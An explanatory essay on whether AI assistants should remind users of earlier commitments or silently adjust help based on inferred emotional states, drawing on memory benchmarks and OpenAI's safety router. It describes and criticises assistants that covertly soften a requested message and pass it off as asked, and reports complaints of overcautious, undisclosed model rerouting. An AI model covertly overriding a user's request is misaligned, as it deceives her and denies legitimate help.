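# Reminding users of what they said earlier, or adjusting an AI assistant's help without telling them

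## Two ways to answer a request the user may regret

AI assistants can now retain what a user tells them and use it in later conversations. People sometimes ask these assistants for things while angry, drunk or distressed that they would turn down the next morning. A designer who wants to address this without having the assistant refuse has two options. In a *reminder design*, the assistant shows the user something she said earlier, when calm, and lets her decide. In a *silent adjustment*, the assistant changes the content, tone, speed or source of its help without telling her. It usually does this in response to an *inferred state*, which is the system's estimate, from her text or behaviour, that she is angry, intoxicated or distressed.

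A user might tell her assistant on a Sunday, "When I'm furious with my sister I write things I regret. Don't let me send anything the same night." On Thursday at 11:40 pm, she asks it to write a cutting message to her sister that she can send now.

An assistant designed to remind users might reply, "On Sunday, September 27, you told me, 'When I'm furious with my sister I write things I regret. Don't let me send anything the same night.' Do you want to leave this until tomorrow, or should I write it now?" If she says to write it now, the assistant writes a cutting message.

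If the assistant adjusts silently, she gets a draft straight away: "Here's your message: 'I'm hurt about what happened and I need some space before we talk. I'll call you at the weekend.'" The assistant inferred from the late hour and her wording that she was angry, so it removed anything cutting and presented the milder message as what she had asked for. She may notice and ask again, or she may send it, believing it's the sharpest message the assistant will write.

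Neither reply does what she asked for on Sunday. She said "don't let me send anything", but she can override the reminder with one word, and the softened draft practically encourages her to send something that night. An assistant that took her literally would write nothing until Friday, though she could still type the message herself. The reminder at least repeats her own instruction, while the softened draft follows the developer's idea of a better text message, which she never asked for.

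### Hot states, calm states and the gap between them

On Thursday the user is in a *hot state*, in which strong feeling or intoxication changes what a person wants. On Sunday she was in a calm, or *cold*, state. George Loewenstein, an economist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied the mistakes people make about how these states affect them, known as the *hot-cold empathy gap*. Calm people underestimate how much a hot state will change their preferences and behaviour. People in a hot state underestimate how much it is influencing them, so they think their present wishes are more stable than they are.

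Michael Sayette of the University of Pittsburgh, Loewenstein and colleagues tested the calm person's side of this on 98 smokers, in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008). One group came to a first session after 12 hours without a cigarette, and each of them held a lit one without smoking it. A second group had smoked right up to the start. Everyone in both groups then named the least money they would take to put off smoking by five minutes at a later session, when they would all be craving. At that later session the experimenters let them change the figure. Nearly half of those who had named their price while calm now wanted more, against a quarter of those who had named it while craving, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?*, the press release on the study. (A comparison group attended only the second session.)

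The calm people were the ones who underestimated what they would want in a hot state, though a quarter of the craving group also revised upwards. The result therefore doesn't show that calm wishes are real and hot wishes are noise. In the sister case, the user on Sunday probably cannot picture how badly she will want to send that message on Thursday, so she may well choose too weak a safeguard. The prices people put on a cigarette can't settle whether Thursday's wish should give way to Sunday's.

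Findings about craving also may not apply to anger. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* lists earlier research on tobacco craving, thirst, embarrassment at performing in public, social pain and heroin addiction, but not anger. Loewenstein does include anger and fear among the states that are hard to imagine from outside, in Hidden Brain's *In The Heat Of The Moment*. That is plausible, but applying it to a furious message at midnight still means extrapolating from research on similar states.

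The gap also seems to affect how people explain past behaviour. In the experiments in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, tired people attributed past behaviour mainly to bodily drives such as fatigue, while rested people gave those drives less weight and credited other causes, even when the behaviour was their own. If anger works the same way, a calm person looking back on an old quarrel will tend to underestimate the anger's effect. The user in the example has already noticed the pattern in herself, so her statement on Sunday, if anything, probably understates it.

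Another reason to be suspicious of Thursday's request is that she presumably expects to feel better after sending the message, and she may be wrong. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) had students play an investment game in which a simulated player urged everybody to cooperate and then kept her own money. Some students could pay five cents to take fifteen from the player, as often as they liked, and 14 out of 15 did. Their mood afterwards averaged 3.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for students who never got the chance to punish her. A third group, who only imagined punishing her, predicted an average mood of 4.53. Ten minutes later, the students who had punished the player were still thinking about her more than the others were.

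This experiment does not test the hot-cold gap, because the students making the predictions had just played against the same cheat. It also had only 15 people in each group, the stakes were a few dollars, and the cheat was a stranger in a game rather than a sister. It does suggest that people can be wrong about revenge while the grievance is fresh, as it is when the Thursday request arrives.

### What differs between the two replies

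The two replies are hard to rank because they differ in two respects. The assistant acts either on the user's own words or on a state it has inferred, and it either shows her that basis or hides it. These choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

| Basis for acting | Shown to the user | Hidden from the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own words | The assistant quotes Sunday's statement, with its date, and asks what she wants. | The assistant retrieves Sunday's statement, does not mention it, and softens the draft because of it. |
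| An inferred state | The assistant writes: "You sound angry. Do you want the sharp version now, or a milder one?" | The assistant estimates from the hour and the wording that she is angry, and passes off a softened draft as what she asked for. |

In both cells on the right, the assistant adjusts its help silently. The usual argument compares opposite corners of the table, showing the user her own words and silently acting on an inferred state. If people prefer the first, it might be because the assistant was open with them, or because they would rather read their own words than a machine's guess about their mood. The other two corners can separate these explanations. Users object to the concealment if they mind the hidden use of Sunday's statement as much as a hidden guess. If "You sound angry" annoys them about as much as the silent softening does, they object to being guessed about.

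Real assistants already fall into some of the less discussed cells. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed users of AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as a friend, partner or character in a story. One user described a companion that asked "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke, two days after she had been in a low mood. The companion had inferred her mood incorrectly, but she could see the mistake because it asked her openly. She would have had nothing to correct if it had only become gentler with her.

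Hidden use of a user's own history is not always unwelcome either. Another interviewee liked it when a role-play character repeated a familiar gesture, putting her hand in his pocket, without announcing that he remembered it. Guo and colleagues propose a procedure that lets a remembered item shape a reply without appearing in it, but they warn that "Implicit use is still use". A companion that has been told not to bring something up should not take that as permission to act on it covertly. A softened draft to the sister is less acceptable than the gesture, though both are silent, because it overrides what the user has just asked for, while the gesture continued something the user enjoyed.

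OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes on earlier conversation. These are harder to classify because a model writes them from what users have said, and OpenAI does not say whether users see them.

An assistant can show its basis and still decide for her: "I've made this gentler because you sound angry." She can then object, though the assistant didn't ask her first. If the basis is hidden, she can object only if she works it out. Research on nudges, design features that steer people's choices without forcing them, has a related distinction. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, sorted 87 such mechanisms and put reminders of goals and commitments made in advance under "decision assistance", meaning help with something the person already wants to do.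 They note that a system that filters out some options entirely violates the freedom of choice that one definition of digital nudging requires. The softened draft comes close to that because it removes the option of a cutting message without telling her.

The rows of the table can overlap. Sunday's statement applies "when I'm furious", so to apply it on Thursday, the assistant still has to infer whether she is furious. It could instead tie the reminder to something it can check without judging her mood, such as a late-night message to her sister, and let her decide whether she is furious.

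Google took roughly that route in 2008 with Mail Goggles, an experimental feature for people who send emails they later regret, which it introduced to students in *Gmail Labs*. The user switched it on in advance. It then made her answer maths questions before the mail could go, by default only on weekend nights, though she could change the hours, as TechRadar's *Google's Mail Goggles stops drunken messages* explained. The clock decided when to step in. The sums were a crude test of drunkenness, but an open one, and she had signed up for it. (They would do little for somebody sober, furious and good at arithmetic.)

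Some checks fit neither row. In *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, Wang, Leon and colleagues built prompts that got Facebook users to consider the content and context of a post before publishing it. A general prompt like this requires no memory of the user and no guess about her mood. If asking "are you sure?" works as well as reminding her of what she said on Sunday, there is less reason to store what she said.

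### Three kinds of earlier statement

An *earlier statement* is something the user told the assistant before the present request, in a state she would now call calm. It may be a passing remark that doesn't ask the assistant to do anything, such as "My sister and I always fight around the holidays." It may also state a preference ("I'd rather be kind to her, even when she isn't") or ask the assistant to hold her to something ("Don't let me send anything the same night"). An assistant that quotes all of these back with the same seriousness will misinterpret at least some of them.

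Passing remarks soon go out of date. One of the people Guo and colleagues interviewed had mentioned a temporary mood and would have preferred that the system not keep it, or keep it for no more than a week. Preferences last longer, but people change them, sometimes just for the day. Another interviewee had asked for something iced to cool down, and the companion kept reminding her to avoid cold drinks. "He does not respect my current choice", she complained. Guo and colleagues interviewed eight people, so these examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

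Guo and colleagues conclude from such cases that an explicit update replaces the old record, within its scope. That is obviously right for drinks, but in the sister example it would void the user's Sunday statement as soon as she asks for the message on Thursday. She asked to be held to that statement because she expected to change her mind, so the change of mind cannot by itself cancel it. Guo and colleagues allow for this by treating one sort of *standing agreement* as binding. A standing agreement is a rule that the user has set in advance for what the assistant should do in a named situation. Theirs is an agreement to *ask first*, which means the assistant must get permission before using or mentioning something remembered. Sunday's second sentence also sets a rule (nothing goes out that night) for a named situation (fury at her sister), but following it requires much more of the assistant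 than asking a question.

*Self-binding* means arranging, while calm, for one's later choices to be limited. Some psychiatric patients do this through plans they write when well. Software designers also build tools for it, which Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) call "commitment interfaces" in *SwitchTube*. The user sets a goal and the tool holds her to it, as when a browser extension locks her out of Facebook after 30 minutes. Deciding how strict to make these tools remains difficult. Apple's Screen Time lets people dismiss their own limit with a tap, and they often do. Freedom blocks websites with no override, and Lukoff and colleagues warn that such strictness often frustrates people into abandoning the tool.

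On that scale, the reminder design is very weak enforcement, because tapping "Write it now" takes no more effort than tapping the alternative. Refusing to draft anything before morning would be much closer to what she asked for, but it might send her to a different app. The silent adjustment doesn't really belong on the scale, because a commitment interface enforces a limit the user chose, and she never chose to have her messages rewritten.

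Only the second of her two sentences on Sunday is a request. The first, "When I'm furious with my sister I write things I regret," is a remark about herself. If a memory system summarizes both as "user regrets angry messages," it loses the request, and on Thursday the assistant would have a description of her temper but no instruction to follow.

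## How an assistant finds and shows an earlier statement

To quote a user's statement from Sunday on Thursday night, the assistant must have saved it, must find it when the new request comes in, and must decide whether it still applies. It must then mention the statement while the user can still act on it. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, mostly on invented users, and models fail fairly often at each step tested.

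### Noticing that a statement is worth keeping

This step takes a stretch of conversation and produces a candidate memory, or nothing. Some systems do it with an extra model call that the user never sees. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can talk to in chat apps such as Discord, has an optional feature that works this way. According to OpenClaw's *Inferred commitments*, the extra call may run after the agent replies, and it checks the recent exchange for a reason to follow up later. If a user mentions an interview tomorrow, the agent may ask afterwards how it went, and if she says she is exhausted, it may later ask whether she slept. OpenClaw sorts these follow-ups into events, deadlines, "care" check-ins and open loops (unfinished business).

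For each one, the pass stores a time window, a short suggested message and the channel where the conversation took place. When the time comes, the model either sends one check-in or drops the matter. Users have to switch the feature on, and they can list and dismiss what it has stored.

Sunday's rule would fit this feature badly. A stored follow-up comes due at a set time, but she needs the rule whenever she is furious, which could be at any time. The prompt for the check-in leaves out the original conversation, so the agent couldn't quote her. It also warns the model not to follow instructions in the stored data, presumably in case somebody has planted some there. That precaution is sensible, but it could lead the model to ignore "Don't let me send anything", which is also an instruction. OpenClaw keeps lasting facts in a separate memory file, which would suit the rule better.

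Whether a system can recall a statement later depends heavily on how the user said it. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) planted 1,000 preferences in the chat histories of 50 invented users, with three versions of each. In the explicit version, the user states the preference. In the incidental version, the user mentions it during another task, such as polishing an email that refers to sneezing. In the inferential version, the model has to work it out from what the user does and asks about. Mem0, the strongest dedicated memory system they tested, recalled 97.7% of the explicit preferences, 52.3% of the inferential ones and 30.9% of the incidental ones. The misses include failures to find a stored memory as well as failures to store it. A system like this would probably recall Sunday's rule if she stated it on its own, but might well miss it if she mentioned it in a request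 to fix the wording of a birthday card.

### Storing the words or a summary

The candidate then becomes a record, which can hold the user's exact words, a summary or both. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how commercial assistants increasingly keep a list of short text statements about the user and give it to the model at the start of each new conversation.

Statements lose qualifications when they are shortened. "When I'm furious with my sister I write things I regret" can become "user has a bad temper", which leaves out both the sister and the fact that the user was describing moments of fury. Several people whom Guo and colleagues interviewed had experienced this problem. One complained that a companion treated them as introverted everywhere, though they were sometimes outgoing. Another said that a companion still treated them as "very guarded" even when they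 spoke openly. Similarly, an assistant can mistake a user's behavior on one bad evening for a personality trait.

Assistants also sometimes apply a record to the wrong person. One interviewee found that an assistant had put details of the interviewee's studies into material about someone else. Pulipaka and colleagues saw models make a similar mistake, applying the user's traits to a third party in a parallel situation, with an average failure rate of 45.1% on cases of that type. If the user asked for help on behalf of a friend who had also fallen out with a sister, the assistant might quote the user's own rule back to her.

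Storing the user's exact words keeps their qualifications, but models can have trouble using raw conversation. Feng and colleagues took 722 cases in which Mem0 had recalled a preference when asked but hadn't acted on it. Giving the model the original passage fixed 31% of them. Another 53% were fixed only when the researchers stated the preference in a plain sentence, and 16% failed even then. That is a reason to store both a plain statement for the model to act on and the original, with its date, to show the user. The test used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so newer models may need less help.

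### Retrieving it when the request arrives

On Thursday the system returns the few stored records that seem relevant to the new request. Many systems search by similarity of meaning, which can turn up the wrong memory. Ding, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Root Memory*, give the example of a user who likes fish tanks and asks for advice about one. A search easily finds that she likes fish tanks, but it may miss that she has a cat, which could get at the fish in an open tank.

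Ding and colleagues built 2,216 questions on this pattern. One common search method put the look-alike memory among its top 30 results 82.67% of the time, but the decisive memory only 26.90% of the time. The researchers made the questions hard on purpose by choosing decisive memories that looked unrelated to the request. Sunday's statement mentions her sister, so a search for "a cutting message to my sister" would probably find it. A search for "Write something to Anna that will really sting" might miss it, unless the system knows that Anna is her sister.

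Ding and colleagues had a model turn memories into rules in advance. Each rule contains a condition, what to do when it is met, and the supporting facts. This raised accuracy on their multiple-choice questions to 55.23%, from 43.41% with the best conventional search. Sunday's statement already has this form, so a system would only need to leave it intact.

A system could also skip the search and give the model the user's complete memory. GPT-5.1 got 70.35% of the same questions right this way. But models then use memories they should ignore. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models lists of about ten memories each and tested them on 500 cases. In 200 of these, the list included irrelevant memories from a different part of the user's life. These memories distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases. In another 200, the list included the user's beliefs or self-image, and the question called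 for a neutral answer. The median failure rate in those cases was 97.8%.

Those numbers overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as failed if any one of three attempts went wrong. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 4% of the irrelevant-memory cases, but failed 59% of the cases about beliefs.

The cases about beliefs are relevant on Thursday because the assistant's memory probably contains her complaints about her sister as well as her rule. An assistant that sees both could quote the rule and, in the same reply, agree that her sister deserved it.

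Stricter filtering doesn't solve the problem either. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the similarity threshold for showing a memory to the model, failures on the irrelevant-memory cases fell from 50% to zero. But failures to use memories that would have helped rose from 20% to 97%, so an assistant with that setting would almost never remind her of anything. Having a second model choose the memories cut the irrelevant-memory failures to 31%, while failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%.

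### Connecting the statement to the request

When the right record is available, the model still has to recognize that it is relevant to the request. Feng and colleagues tested this by checking each preference in two ways. In the "Know" test, they asked about the preference directly, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the "Act" test, they gave the model a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it.

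The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini scored 16.3% by itself and 54.6% with Mem0. Systems did worst with health preferences and second worst with emotional ones, although they recalled emotional preferences best.

Thursday's request works like an Act test. The user asks for a message to her sister, and the assistant has to connect that request to her earlier rule without being asked about it. This is one of the areas where models make such connections least reliably. A developer who checks the memory feature by asking "What did I tell you about my sister?" could get a perfect answer even if the product never reminds the user of her rule when she asks for a message.

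### Checking that it still applies

Next, the system compares the old record with everything the user has said since, and decides whether to keep, update or drop it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 scenarios in which something about the user had changed. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained one. They also had trouble recognizing when one change should cancel related memories. For example, the user might mention on Wednesday that she and her sister have made a pact to tell each other straight away when something is bothering them. The pact probably changes Sunday's rule, even though she didn't mention the rule.

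Guo and colleagues wrote a procedure for this step and for the decision that follows it. They had interviewed 14 people in all, six in an exploratory round and eight about memory. The procedure, called Reconsider, is a long prompt that takes the model through five checks on each remembered item. Passing one check can't make up for failing another. This is how Sunday's statement fares:

| Check | What the model has to settle | Sunday's statement on Thursday night |
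|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whose information is it, how old is it, and does it still hold? | It is hers and four days old. Her new request conflicts with it, but she made the rule for requests like this. |
| Permission | Does the user allow this use now? | She asked for it and hasn't closed the subject since. |
| Added value | What would go wrong without it? | The assistant would help her break her own rule without mentioning it. |
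| Reason to use it now | Does the present moment call for it? | She wants to send the message tonight, which is what the rule forbids. |
| Scope | How much does the memory support? | It covers angry messages to her sister on the same night. It doesn't show that she wants gentler wording. |

The model is most likely to make a mistake when judging whether the rule is still valid, because it may treat Thursday's request as an update and discard the rule.

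After the checks, the assistant can ignore the earlier statement, let it shape the reply without mentioning it, mention it, or ask before bringing it up. Ignoring Sunday's statement would mean writing the message as requested. Using it without mentioning it could lead to the softened draft, which the scope check should rule out. If the assistant asks first, it must not reveal the memory in the question, so it would have to say something like "Can I bring up something you asked me to hold you to?" That is an odd question for someone who requested the reminder, and it gives her an easy way to avoid hearing it while she is furious. Mentioning the statement fits best. The assistant can then ask what she wants to do about the message, which is a different question from whether it may use the memory.

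### How well the five checks worked

Guo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios based on the eight memory interviews. Five models answered each scenario twice, once with Reconsider and once with brief rules such as not inventing history. Two other models, GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, then compared the 400 pairs of answers without being told which one used Reconsider. GPT-6 Pro chose the Reconsider answer in 36.5% of pairs and the other answer in 21.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 chose the Reconsider answer in 50.8% and the other in 28.0%. Each model rated its remaining pairs as ties.

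The gains varied a lot between models. Both judges found clear improvements for DeepSeek and Gemini, but for Grok only the result from the judge GPT-6 Pro was statistically clear. Neither judge found a significant gain for Claude. For GPT, one judge found a drop of 6.2 points and the other a gain of 17.5, but neither change was clearly different from zero.

Some of the improvement probably had little to do with memory. Reconsider also contains general advice on how to talk to people, which the brief rules lacked. Guo and colleagues therefore also compared the full prompt, on DeepSeek and Claude, with a version that kept the general advice but left out the memory instructions. DeepSeek's margins fell from 41 and 35 points to 10 and 9. For the two models together, the full prompt won by 5.6 points with one judge and 7.5 with the other, and Guo and colleagues say this doesn't establish that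 the memory instructions help.

No people rated the answers. When both judges picked a winner, they agreed only 68% of the time, and in a separate rating exercise each rated models from its own company relatively highly. The scenarios also came from the experiences of people who use AI companions. It is therefore unclear whether the checks would help with an angry request at midnight, though they seem like reasonable things to get right.

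### Choosing the moment

Once the system has found a statement that applies, it has to decide when to raise it, because even a relevant memory can come up at a bad time. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees described a role-play character who abandoned a life-or-death conflict to soothe a remembered fear of thunder. In one test scenario, a user has finished an exam, thinks it went well and wants to celebrate. Without Reconsider, DeepSeek brought up the user's sleeplessness and worries about failing by suggesting that the user put them aside. Both judges preferred the reply that didn't mention them.

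An assistant can also be too restrained. In another scenario, a user says "that thing" is keeping her awake, and the history contains two possible meanings, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With Reconsider, Grok said it couldn't guess which one it was and mentioned neither. The judges preferred the answer that named both and asked which she meant.

For the sister message, the best time for the reminder depends on whether the assistant can send messages. Sunday's rule is about sending, and she may want to write the cruel version just to vent. An assistant that can send messages could write the draft immediately and remind her of the rule when she tries to send it. If it can only write text for her to copy, it can't tell when she sends the message, so the reminder has to come before the draft or with it. That will sometimes interrupt her when she didn't intend to break the rule.

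### Wording the reminder

The last step turns the stored record into a sentence for the user to read. Here are three ways to word the same reminder:

- **Quotation:** "On Sunday you told me, 'Don't let me send anything the same night.'"
- **Paraphrase:** "You've said you'd rather not message your sister when you're upset."
- **Question:** "Is this one you'd want to leave until morning?"

Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, had 169 people talk to a chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing. The chatbot quoted one group's words from the previous week, paraphrased another group's, and referred only generally to the earlier conversation with a third. The first two groups found the chatbot more engaging and intelligent than the third did, though quotation also raised some privacy concerns.

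Cox and colleagues then interviewed 15 of the participants and showed them all three versions. Ten preferred the paraphrase, which people found more natural, five preferred the quotation, and all 15 ranked the general reference last. Some of those who liked quotation didn't trust a chatbot to paraphrase them accurately, or wanted it to hold them to what they had said. Others found quotation "creepy" or said it was "guilt-tripping" them. Cox and colleagues suggest that quotation may suit a statement that works like a contract with oneself, and Sunday's rule fits that description fairly well.

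The paraphrase above changes "furious" to "upset", turns an instruction into a mild preference, and drops the time limit. The user could truthfully reply that she never said that. The flossing study couldn't have detected this kind of language model error, because the researchers wrote the paraphrases themselves and the software only chose between them.

Cox and colleagues didn't test a question. By asking one, the assistant avoids misquoting her and lets her judge whether Sunday's rule applies. But it doesn't tell her that the rule is her own, so she may take the question as the assistant's opinion of her message and ignore it. The assistant also uses her earlier statement without showing it to her, which a reminder design is supposed to avoid.

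Quoting her and then asking what she wants to do gets most of the benefits of both. Quoting only the sentence with her instruction would probably help. "I write things I regret" is the part most likely to sound like a telling-off at 11:40 at night, and she didn't ask the assistant to enforce it.

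## How an assistant infers a user's state and changes its help unannounced

To adjust its help to a user's inferred state, an assistant needs a guess about that state and a rule for what to do with the guess. Unlike a reminder, this doesn't require storing and retrieving what the user said earlier, so it can work on the user's first message.

### From signals to a changed reply

An assistant learns most about a user's state from wording, such as insults, capital letters, typos or "I can't do this any more." The time of the message adds a little, since more people are drunk at 11:40 pm than at 11:40 am, but nurses coming off a shift also write late at night. The assistant can also use earlier messages in the same conversation and, if the system keeps notes, earlier conversations. OpenAI uses this history to look for signs of suicide and violence, because a request that looks ordinary on its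 own may mean something different after earlier messages showing distress.

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can turn these signals into a score that estimates how likely it is that the user is, for example, distressed. The assistant changes its help when a message scores above a threshold set by the developer. Lowering the threshold catches more users who are in trouble, but also more who are only annoyed. The right threshold depends on whether it's worse to miss someone in trouble or to bother someone who isn't, which the scores don't measure.

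Some systems don't use a separate classifier. Developers can instead train the model that writes the reply to detect distress and respond differently, in which case there may be no score or threshold to inspect.

Once the system has decided that the user is angry, it can change several things about Thursday's message to her sister:

| What changes | What she might get on Thursday | What could give it away |
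|---|---|---|
| Tone | The draft says "I'm hurt" where she wanted "you've always been selfish". | Very little, unless she asks for a harsher version. |
| Detail | The draft leaves out the money her sister never paid back. | The gap, though she may think the assistant forgot. |
| Partial refusal | The assistant writes the complaint but not the insults. | The refusal, if the assistant mentions it. |
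| Speed | The draft takes a minute instead of a few seconds. | The wait, which looks like a slow connection. |
| The model that answers | A more cautious model writes the draft. | A label, if the developer shows one. |

ChatGPT does some of this. In high-risk conversations, OpenAI trains it to calm things down, withhold harmful details and suggest safer alternatives, while still answering the parts of a request that seem safe. These adjustments aren't completely silent, because a user will almost certainly notice a crisis hotline number in a reply, even if she doesn't know what triggered it. The softened draft is much harder to notice because it looks like an ordinary answer.

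### OpenAI's safety router

A *safety router* sends flagged messages to a different, more cautious model. OpenAI announced one on September 2, 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and reasoning models, which think longer before answering. OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, such as when its system detected "acute distress", whichever model the user had selected. It said it would do this because reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI didn't say in the post whether it would notify users of a switch.

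On September 27, someone posted on X that ChatGPT was passing messages to a model OpenAI had never documented. The next day, a user called Lex published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), which examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. The technical data behind each reply included the name of the model that wrote it, which for some replies was "gpt-5-chat-safety".

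Lex's best evidence is a pair of nearly identical requests. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the model Lex had chosen, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. (Nexus was Lex's name for the chatbot's persona.) Nothing in the second request suggests distress.

The findings are good evidence that the router existed and was sometimes triggered by harmless messages, but weak evidence about what triggers it, so Lex overstates them by calling them "irrefutable". All 48 exchanges came from one user's tests, and many were addressed to a named persona. The second request differs from the first in both its praise and its use of the name. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that other users confirmed similar results.

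Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on X in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley said that OpenAI had started testing the router, and that ChatGPT might switch models mid-chat when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router worked message by message, any switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* quotes him as adding that OpenAI wanted to learn from real use before a wider rollout.

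Turley described this as something OpenAI had previously mentioned, which is only partly true, because "sensitive and emotional topics" covers far more than acute distress. It could include a wedding speech, for example. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that it wasn't clear how sensitive a topic had to be before the model changed.

Naming the model only on request is less useful when a router chooses a model for each message. The user has to suspect a switch before she'll think to ask. Her question is also a new message, so the router chooses again. If it chooses the usual model, that model may correctly name itself without telling her which model wrote the reply she was asking about.

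Users had other ways to find out which model had written an answer, but OpenAI left it to them to look. An earlier update let them see the model by hovering over the Regenerate button, The Decoder reported. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a label on some replies saying that GPT-5 had written them. *Complaints about secretly switching models* describes a screen that still showed "GPT-4o" after the switch. Both could be right if the menu kept showing the chosen model while a small label under the reply named the real one.

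### What users objected to

Paying subscribers were annoyed that the system could override their choice of model. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". Subscribers could not turn the routing off, which Nield compared to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house.

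Users also complained that the router kept misjudging them. The safety router came to dominate a question-and-answer session that OpenAI later held on Reddit about its GPT-5.1 model. Users said the router had reacted to venting about work, harmless romantic language and fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games, according to The Decoder. Some neurodivergent users and people under stress who had used ChatGPT to organize their thoughts now found it overcautious about neutral statements.

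A few reports don't fit Turley's description. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber said the chat was stuck on a restricted model whatever the topic. According to the subscriber, OpenAI's support staff had attributed this to the safety routing test, but the subscriber suspected a bug.

It's hard to tell from the complaints how much people minded the secrecy. Many of the people complaining were also attached to GPT-4o, an older and warmer model, and would probably have objected to a clearly labelled switch too. The Reddit session drew more than 1,200 comments, but The Decoder notes that the forum attracts heavy users, while most people never use the model menu. BusinessGhana reported that some users and experts welcomed the router.

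### Whether the routing continues in late 2026

Within a week of Turley's post, OpenAI changed where the router sent sensitive messages. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, by October 3, 2025 it had trained GPT-5 Instant, a chat model, to handle distress as well as its reasoning model did. Sensitive messages from users who had selected the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model would now go to GPT-5 Instant, which could answer sooner. ChatGPT would still name the active model when asked.

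For anyone already using GPT-5 Instant, this removed the switch between models, because the same model now detected the distress and adjusted its reply. A user who asked which model was active would get a true answer, but it wouldn't show whether her help had changed.

Users were still encountering the router during the GPT-5.1 session, when some of the replies they received were labeled "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". There is little documentation after that. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Its model notes have no further entry on safety routing up to May 28, 2026. Its *ChatGPT release notes* have none between September 21 and October 30, 2026, when OpenAI added the GPT-6 models to ordinary chats.

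OpenAI hasn't announced in those notes that the routing has ended. It also hasn't confirmed there that the routing, or the promise to name the model on request, applies to GPT-6. Some version of the routing may well continue, because OpenAI has expanded its other safety measures in the meantime, but that is a guess.

Two later changes affected the general choice between lighter and heavier models but did not end safety routing. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending some questions from free and Go users to a reasoning model, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. In 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* described a setting that turns off automatic switching. Neither report shows that users can opt out of being rerouted for sounding upset.

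### Safety summaries

The 2025 router responded to a conversation as it happened. OpenAI's *safety summaries*, announced on May 14, 2026, carry information from one conversation to another. Someone might hint at violent intentions in one chat and ask a related, ordinary-looking question in another two days later. Without information from the first chat, ChatGPT would have no reason to be careful in the second.

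A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and not for general memory or personalization. Its description wouldn't cover an ordinary angry message to a sister. Mental health experts advised on when the system should create a summary and how long ChatGPT should consider it, but OpenAI didn't publish the time limit.

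OpenAI tested the change on difficult conversations built to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. Within one long conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively.

These figures all come from OpenAI, which doesn't give the starting rates. If "39%" is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 30% to about 42%, or from 70% to about 97%. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the extra context more carefully, so the gains don't show the effect of the summaries alone.

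The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or models gave the scores. The factuality average also doesn't show how errors are distributed, which matters to the people the summaries describe. Nearly all the summaries could have a small flaw or, on a scale that starts at 1, about one in six could be badly wrong and the rest perfect.

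OpenAI also found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries in everyday chats. That's reassuring for most users, but everyday chats will seldom involve a summary. We can learn little from this result about somebody whose summary is wrong.

The announcement didn't say whether users can see or correct these notes, but OpenAI's help articles partly answer that. *Memory in ChatGPT* explained in October 2026 that users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about them, correct it, delete it, or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again. A list of sources may appear under a personalized reply. But turning memory off doesn't stop "limited safety and security uses of context", which OpenAI treats as separate from personalization. ChatGPT may use such context even in a temporary chat, which otherwise adds nothing to its memory of the user.

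OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* confirms that the memory setting doesn't switch off these safety features. Users can correct what ChatGPT remembers about their favourite restaurants, for example, but neither article describes a way to read, correct or delete a safety summary, which may record whether a user is dangerous. Most individual users can ask for a copy of their data, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the copy includes the summaries.

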